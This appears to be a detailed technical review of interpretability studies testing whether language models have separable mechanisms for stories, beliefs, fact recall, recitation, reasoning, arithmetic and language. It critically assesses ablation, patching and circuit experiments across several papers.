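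Liu and colleagues tested the suggestion that hallucination is a form of storytelling. If it is, ablating narrative features should make truthful answers more likely. Ablating them did so on TruthfulQA, which contrasts true answers with common misconceptions, but it had no clear effect on BEGIN, and on FaithDial it made Gemma worse at preferring faithful responses. The tests scored prewritten answers, so they don't measure how often a model would make things up in its own writing.

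### How selective is the damage?

The gap between story completion and science questions is the study's best evidence for a separate mechanism. However, the 2.6-point gain on OpenBookQA is misleading because it is relative to ablating random features. Ablating the selected features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 0.5 points, while ablating random ones lowered it by 3.1.

OpenBookQA is also a poor test of knowledge learned in training, because each prompt begins with the scientific fact that the model needs to apply. The result suggests that the selected features matter little for using a stated fact in a science question, but they might still matter for recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

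The answer formats differ too. In story completion, the model's score depends on the probability of a whole sentence, while in the science test it only has to choose a letter. CosmosQA also uses letters, and its scores fell much less than those for story completion. The format can't explain everything, because the hallucination tests score whole responses and none fell by more than 2 points.

Even with a better control, the study wouldn't show a double dissociation, because Liu and colleagues didn't ablate a matching set of fact components to see whether story completion stayed intact. The selected features also didn't prove essential for stories, since the models could still do much of the task without them. Gemma's raw accuracy on English story completion fell from 82.7% to 71.1% and Llama's from 85.0% to 77.9%, both well above the 50% expected by chance.

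The choice of random sets may also make the damage look more selective than it is. Liu and colleagues matched the random sets to the selected features in size but not in activity. With about 100 of 16,000 features active in each layer, a random set of 2,529 should typically include only about 15 active features per token across Gemma's 26 layers. The selected features are probably active far more often, because a feature that is silent in most passages is unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.5. Ablating them would then remove much more of the residual stream. But activity alone doesn't explain the whole pattern, since ablating the selected features did less damage than ablating random ones on Gemma's science questions.

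Some of the selected features appear to track punctuation. One in Gemma, automatically labelled as responding to "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Each passage contains five sentences, so full stops make up a larger share of the tokens when the sentences are short. Stories probably have shorter sentences than contracts and scientific abstracts, in which case a feature for full stops would be selected even if it represented nothing about characters or events. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models seem to rely partly on such surface cues, but they didn't repeat the ablations without the punctuation features.

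Every earlier head and MLP layer may have contributed to an SAE feature's activity, so ablating a feature removes a signal without identifying the components that produced it. Those components may also serve other tasks. The neurons are actual components, but ablating thousands of them lowered English story completion by only 1.3 points in Gemma and not at all in Llama. The study therefore gives good evidence that models represent some properties of stories, and much weaker evidence that particular layers or heads are specialised for them. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have found a separate memory system, and they say it is an open question how these components are organised.

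### Characters and lookbacks

To continue the story in which Mara hides a letter under the floorboards, a model has to keep track of where the letter is and whether her brother knows. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In one of their stories, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The researchers then asked the model what one character believes a container holds.

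If the question is about Carla and the cup, the model appears to find the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink with an ordering ID, a signal in the residual stream for whether the item came first or second among its kind.
2. Attention heads copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also has its own ID, "second drink".
3. After the question, heads copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. A query made from these IDs matches the key at "coffee" and retrieves the ID "second drink".
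4. Heads in later layers use this ID to find the second drink in the story and copy the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the two retrievals a lookback. As in an induction circuit, a query finds a matching position earlier in the text, but in a lookback the model copies the same ID both to the place that holds the information and to the place that will need it.

An activation patching experiment supports the idea that the model retrieves an ID before the word itself. The researchers prepared a second story in which Carla came first and the drinks were different, so the correct answer was "tea". They took the model's state at the last token of this story and inserted it at the same point in the original, where the correct answer was "coffee". When they patched the layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so the state already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52,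 the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The simplest explanation is that the patched state contained only "first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

When a story states that one character can see the other's actions, another lookback brings in information about the observed character. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what that information is, partly because their stories had only two characters.

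None of these steps requires a plot. The IDs mark order, and Prakash and colleagues build on earlier work that found similar IDs when models matched entities with their attributes. They expect lookbacks to play a role in many kinds of reasoning about a prompt. If so, ablating the heads involved should harm performance on much more than stories, though they didn't test this. They did find supporting evidence in two other models and a second set of stories. However, the main experiments each used 80 stories built from templates, and each story ended with a question that the model had answered correctly. A model writing freely has to decide which details matter without such a question.

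### Beliefs, paintings and the past

Stories also contain claims that are true only for one character or only within the fiction. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps such claims separate from reality. One of their prompts was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

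Steele and colleagues used training to find a small subspace of the residual stream, with at most eight dimensions, that controls the answer when swapped between two runs. At the colour token, a subspace trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect across three model families. They call this a shared value slot.

The model chooses between belief and reality elsewhere, at the last token of the question, where the researchers found what they call a router. They gave the model a question it would normally answer with the real colour and replaced the router's signal with one from a prompt about a belief. The model then answered with the believed colour, "blue". The belief prompt was about a different object in a different colour, but that colour never appeared in the answers, so the signal selected which colour to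 report and didn't carry one itself. The routers for belief and reality were largely separate, since using either one for the other's question had at most 28% of the normal effect.

Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback fills the slot when the text doesn't state a character's belief and the model has to infer it from what the character saw. In base models, a part trained on either stated or inferred beliefs also controlled the other kind, with at least 74% of its normal effect.

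Both answers come from the prompt, where "reality" is just another sentence, so the separate routers don't show that a model has one memory system for fiction and another for its trained knowledge. The part that controls the colour is "shared" in that it doesn't depend on whether the colour belongs to the belief or to reality, but the colour token still contains that distinction. A simple classifier could read it from the token with perfect accuracy in almost every layer of one Qwen model.

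In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han asked whether the same mechanism serves other contexts in which something can differ from present reality, such as paintings, films, dreams, hypothetical situations and the past. Linguists call these contexts mental spaces. A typical prompt described a cup as one colour in reality and another in a painting, then ended with "Consider the cup."

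The researchers trained a part of the residual stream to control which colour the model gives for one type of context, then used it unchanged on the others. If $f$ is the share of answers that switch to the other colour, they measured

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{f_{\text{other type}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own type}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 0 means the trained part did no better on other types than a random part of the same size, and 1 means it did as well on them as on its own type. The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism, so two of the three models only just passed, and some of their training runs scored below 0.7.

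Two results suggest some separation. In all three models, a part trained on paintings, the only fictional context in the main transfer test, transferred less well than parts trained on other contexts. The late attention heads that contributed most to the painting's colour were also different from those that contributed most to the real colour. The researchers measured only the heads' direct contributions, so an ablation study would be a good way to test whether the model needs both groups.

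Evidence from the two papers favours a general mechanism for tracking what is true in which context. A model could use it for a story just as it would for a sentence about yesterday. But the evidence comes from one-sentence templates in fairly small models, so whether the same mechanism works for a long narrative remains untested.

### Facts after a story

A model that has just written a story about life inside the sun should still treat the claim that anyone lives there as false. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how stories and role-play affect a model's representation of factuality. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with both answers and trained a classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's internal states. This classifier might detect only which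 answer the model expects to give, so they also trained it on prompts that told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth.

They then compared the classifier's scores, $\phi$, for the correct and incorrect answers to a set of questions:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, \text{correct}) - \phi(q_i, \text{incorrect})\right]$$

A positive margin means that the correct answers look more factual overall, and a negative one means the reverse.

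Lampinen and colleagues inserted conversations into the model's context as though they had really taken place. In one, the model's turns included spiritual claims about chakras and eventually a claim to be a god. Another was about whether the model is conscious. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's actual answers changed too, with accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 77.8% to zero.

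The change was much smaller when a user asked for a science fiction story and the model wrote one than it was in the role-play conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, and a story about a language model, also named Gemma, that became conscious moved it somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation adapts to the role the model is playing, and that it adapts less when the model writes an explicit story than when the model itself makes the claims in a conversation.

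A separate store for fiction could produce this result, but so could a router that selects between claims held in the same residual stream. The researchers also tested only two stories and asked their questions after the stories had ended, so the experiment doesn't show how the model represents a false claim while it is still writing the story. They also couldn't directly test whether the representation affects the answers, because they measured it after the model had received the answer.

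They also warn that an SAE feature may not keep the same meaning throughout a context. Liu and colleagues selected their features using passages with a median length of 104 words, so a feature that tracks agency in a short passage might behave differently several chapters into a novel.

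## Have recall, recitation and reasoning been shown to come apart?

The story study ablated features for narrative but had no matching set for facts. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, carried out both halves of this kind of experiment for fact recall and reasoning, and they report a double dissociation:

| Components ablated | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
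|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, equal number | −2% | −2% |

The experiment behind the table is too small, and its two tasks are too different, to support a functional split, although the results are what we would expect from one. Each ablation harms its own task and harms the other task about as much as random ablation does.

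### A double dissociation from 60 prompts

Fartale and colleagues used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. They recorded the activity of every layer, head and neuron at the last token of each prompt, and labelled each component by the task that produced the stronger or more focused response. By this measure, 583 of the model's 784 heads and about a third of its MLP neurons were specialised. The researchers then ablated components from each group.

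With 30 prompts per task, each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points. A 15% drop is four or five prompts and a 2% drop is less than one, so the figures must be averages over several runs or subsets. Suppose an ablation made the model fail five more recall prompts and one more reasoning prompt. If the ablation harmed both tasks equally, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). Fartale and colleagues split their prompts into five parts to check that components kept their labels, but describe no separate prompts for testing the ablations.

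The abstract reports the same pattern in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The methods section names only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work.

The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in where the model can find the information it needs. One recall prompt asks "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The second prompt is nearly three times as long and contains the answer. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles in which the model has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. In both kinds of reasoning prompt, the model can use information from the prompt, whereas the recall question requires knowledge from training. The ablations may therefore have separated the use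 of trained knowledge from the use of the prompt, as the studies of memory heads and in-context heads tried to do, rather than recall from reasoning.

The layer results don't fit the conclusion either. Fartale and colleagues write that early layers support recall and that layers 17 to 27 support reasoning. But their table of consistently specialised layers lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, two of which are near the bottom of the stack. It lists 15 layers for recall, including 17, 19 and 25. Ablating all 15 would presumably wreck the model, so they must have ablated a much smaller selection of components.

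### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used far more data and divided the model differently. They split the weight matrices of its MLP layers into directions and examined how many texts depend on each.

Curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a given direction. Earlier research had linked individual memorised examples to sharp curvature. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses the relationship, because a direction that matters greatly to only one passage looks flat on average. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, its average curvature is 1. If another direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other 999 texts, its average is only 0.1.

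To estimate the average, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix $W$, they recorded the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$, which measure how the error would change if the matrix's output changed. They summarised these as

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^T], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^T].$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are patterns in the input, and their eigenvalues $\mu_j$ measure how strongly those patterns occur. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are directions in the output, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much they affect the error. The matrix is a sum over all pairs:

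$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^T, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j$$

The approximate curvature of each pair is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. It is high when the layer often receives the input pattern and the model's predictions are sensitive to the output direction.

The edit keeps the highest-curvature pairs that together account for 60% of the total curvature and sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to the two matrices that produce the neuron values in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and left the attention heads unchanged. Each direction generally involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions, so the method doesn't divide the model into separate layers, heads or neurons.

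### What the flat directions contribute

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
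| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The most useful comparison here is between factual questions with and without a source, because one of the tests, TriviaQA, appears in both forms. The edit affected the model much less when the relevant Wikipedia page was added to the same questions. This is good evidence that the flat directions matter more for trained knowledge than for information in the prompt. But a question is also easier when the prompt contains the answer. The result is also only a single dissociation, because Merullo and colleagues report no opposite edit that harms the use of a source and leaves recall intact.

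The gap between recitation and fact recall may come largely from the scoring. A recitation counts as exact only if every token is right, so small losses add up. The quotation test required eight correct tokens in a row. If each token had an independent 80% chance of surviving the edit, the model would pass about 17% of the time, close to its actual rate of 16.1%. That 80% is in the same range as the 74–86% for factual questions. Real tokens aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the edit could damage both abilities by similar amounts and still produce very different scores.

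The edit also harms arithmetic, which most people would call reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation needs directions with few other uses.

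The edit affected some facts much more than others. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. The researchers sorted these relations roughly by how often their subjects and answers appear together in training text, and accuracy fell most for the rarer ones. Bullinaria found the same effect of frequency in small networks without separate systems. The edit seems to separate widely used directions from rarely used ones, as its design would lead us to expect. Recitation and recall of obscure facts depend more on the rarely used directions, but arithmetic does too.

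The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which ignored curvature and removed the weakest directions of the matrices in layer 21, raised perplexity by a similar amount and suppressed recitation about as well. The model still recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. A method trained on known memorised passages suppressed other training passages but left 60% of the quotations, so the curvature edit generalised much better to text from a new source. However, Merullo and colleagues also used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

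### Is recitation one process?

A model can sometimes complete a training passage without having memorised all of it. For example, it may be able to predict much of a numbered list from the beginning. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) asked whether such cases involve different patterns of attention. They studied 64-token passages whose second half Pythia models reproduced exactly when given the first.

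Earlier researchers had sorted these passages into three classes: text with more than five copies in the training data, text that continues a template, and the rest, which the model had apparently learned from a few copies. Dentan and colleagues added a fourth class, text that the model hadn't memorised, and trained image-recognition networks to identify the class from maps of the model's attention weights. If the classes relied on different attention mechanisms, the networks should have been able to tell them apart.

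They did worst on the few-copy class, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 64.7%, and often mistook these passages for one of the other memorised classes. Scores were better with a simpler division into three classes: "guess" passages, whose second half largely follows from the first; all other memorised text ("recall"); and text the model hadn't memorised. The lowest F1 score was then 89.0%. Dentan and colleagues conclude that recitation after a few copies has no distinct attention mechanism.

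The reported counts support a weaker conclusion, that attention during recitation of few-copy passages overlaps heavily with attention during other recitation but can often be told apart from it. The networks identified two thirds of the few-copy passages correctly, while random guessing among four classes would have identified a quarter.

The difference between guessing and recall is clearer. In Pythia-12B, the lower layers were most useful for identifying guess passages, with a peak at layer 6 of 36, where attention linked the second half to similar text in the first half. For recall passages, the top layers were most useful, and attention went mainly to the few tokens just before the current one. Guess passages are often code or lists, so much of their content comes from the prompt. A recitation test that includes them partly measures how well the model uses the prompt, and an ablation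 may lower the score without affecting knowledge learned in training.

All of this evidence comes from attention weights, which don't show what a head outputs. Dentan and colleagues also combined the heads within each layer and left out the MLP layers, so their result can't identify particular heads or rule out a distinct mechanism elsewhere. They performed no ablations, but they cite an earlier experiment in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation and preserved general performance. That result fits the pattern for recall passages.

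### Five heads for arithmetic

Attention heads show a much sharper dissociation for arithmetic. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched six Llama and Qwen models for the five heads whose ablation most harmed a task.

Testing heads one at a time takes over 1,000 evaluations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Bair and colleagues instead ablated random groups of heads and recorded the model's score each time. They then estimated each head's contribution with a regression that assumes most heads have no effect. One hundred evaluations were often enough. The method treats interactions between heads as noise, so it could miss heads that compensate for each other when one is removed.

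The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the models. The general score is the average across four benchmarks, including a broad test of school and professional knowledge.

| Model | Task used to find the heads | Change on the task | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths word problems | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Writing code | −11.7 | −0.7 |
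| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths word problems | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing code | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rhyming | −27.7 | −3.6 |

The maths result also held on data that had not been used to find the heads. In the Llama model, intervening on heads found with word problems lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and intervening on heads found with that test lowered accuracy on word problems by 37.2 points.

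Two heads accounted for 35 points of the loss on word problems. Earlier research on the same Llama model found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so they seem to fetch numbers from the prompt, which is only one step in solving the problem. When Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly. They describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. The curvature edit damaged arithmetic in OLMo-2 without changing any heads, so calculation probably also needs particular directions in the MLP weights.

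A double dissociation between arithmetic and fact recall would also require heads whose ablation harms recall but spares arithmetic. Bair and colleagues looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama they found no small set whose ablation did much damage. In two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced the hazardous-knowledge score to 25%, which is chance level with four options. It also reduced the score on the broad knowledge test to chance, but the average on the remaining general benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers suggest that this head handles knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. They could easily have mistaken it for a memory head if they had run only the hazardous-knowledge test.

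Other heads contributed to almost every task. Ablating one in layer 1 of the larger Llama lowered scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues removed such heads from their lists before measuring selectivity. This is a reasonable way to find specialised heads, but it means the table leaves out the shared ones.

### Language and physical reasoning

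Han, Andreas and colleagues tested a wider division in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers. In a physical task, for example, a torch shines on charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel blade, which reflects it. The researchers scored every MLP neuron at the last token by

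$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and the gradient measures how strongly the neuron affects the choice between the two answers. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for each neuron. For every task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

Overlap here is the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number in at least one of their two sets. It averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks would so share roughly 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Even 6% is far more than the 0.1% we would expect from random draws, though some of the excess must arise because all four domains use mainly the middle and late layers.

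Han and colleagues then gave the selected neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt, always in a different task from the one used to find them. Average accuracy fell by the following numbers of points:

| Neurons changed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
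| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is much stronger evidence than the 60-prompt experiment because the damage carries over to new tasks. Each domain's tasks also suffered far more from changes to their own neurons than from changes to other domains' neurons. Damaging language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while damaging neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The results were similar with other ablation methods and with sets from 0.05% to 5% of the neurons.

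The scoring favours a clean separation. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a prompt gets a score of zero, even if the model needs it for both. The method therefore leaves out many of the neurons that all tasks might share.

Prompt format may also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two worked examples followed by a third case, so neurons that handle this template could affect all seven. Han and colleagues controlled for similarity in meaning and found that GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This counts against an explanation based only on vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence against one based on format, because a model that fails at the tasks may not use the template either.

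The study supports some specialisation by subject matter among MLP neurons, but it doesn't identify a memory system. None of the four domains is fact recall or story continuation, and they don't separate tasks that use trained knowledge from tasks that use information in the prompt. A model needs trained knowledge to know that charcoal absorbs light, but it also needs it for a language task that asks which category sapphires belong to.

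### Language and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026), Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano compared whole circuits. For each of ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they scored the connections between heads and MLP layers and kept the top 2.5% as the task's circuit. To test one task's circuit on another task, they ran the second task with the circuit's connections intact and gave every other connection its value from a corrupted prompt. A score of 1 on this test means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

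Circuits for sums in digits and in words overlapped relatively strongly and could largely replace each other, so the form of the numbers can't explain the results. Circuits for calculating a sum and for merely spelling it out overlapped much less. Overlap between arithmetic and language was low. These are some of the transfer scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit found with | Arithmetic | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Category names |
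|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category names | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for language, as a split would predict. The separation is much weaker in the other direction, with the three language circuits recovering 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's performance on arithmetic. The circuit for category names does better on arithmetic than on the other two language tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, however, language circuits hardly help with arithmetic.

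Kisako and colleagues describe no comparison with random circuits of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.23 to 0.29 overlap reflects shared processing. They also describe no separate prompts for testing the circuits. Their experiment tests whether a circuit is sufficient but doesn't ablate one circuit in an otherwise intact model, so it can't provide the usual kind of double dissociation. They warn that low overlap need not mean independence, since a few shared connections may carry out much of the computation. Caution is also warranted because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that one task can produce several different circuits.

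### Lesions that imitate aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested a finer division, within language itself. The study tried to reproduce two disorders that can follow a stroke: Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and fragmented, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. If different heads supported grammar and meaning, different lesions should produce the two disorders.

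The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They ablated more and more heads until a classifier, trained mainly on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, assigned the answer to the target category, which was either one of the two disorders or aphasia in general. They then restored every head they could without losing the effect. The method worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. In the other 12, the models produced only garbled text.

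The lesions for the two disorders overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Over 13 pairs of lesions, the number of shared heads was three times that expected by chance, and the overlap was statistically significant in 11 pairs. When ablating a single head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

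Results on fresh prompts count even more strongly against separate sets of heads. The lesions looked specific only on the prompt used to find them. When the researchers gave the damaged models other prompts, the targeted disorder appeared in only 1 of 184 answers, but the lesions still harmed both language and knowledge. The median score on a short test of comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. On questions about world facts and history, the log-probability of the right answer fell by a median of 0.89 nats, which cut its probability to about 41% of its previous value.

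*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also reports a more generalisable way to produce the disorders. The researchers subtracted a model's average internal state while reading healthy speech from its average state while reading patients' speech, and added the difference to the residual stream of an undamaged model. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of the 76 answers steered towards it and 13 of the 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the 77 answers steered towards it and 9 of the 76 steered towards Broca's.

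A model can therefore represent the difference between the two kinds of speech even though the search found no separate heads for them. The two directions are very similar, with median cosine similarities between 0.79 and 0.90, so most of what they add is common to both disorders. Researchers also dispute whether the resulting text resembles human aphasia. The paper cites work by Roll and colleagues, who gave damaged language models a set of clinical tests and concluded that the models' errors don't resemble those of patients.
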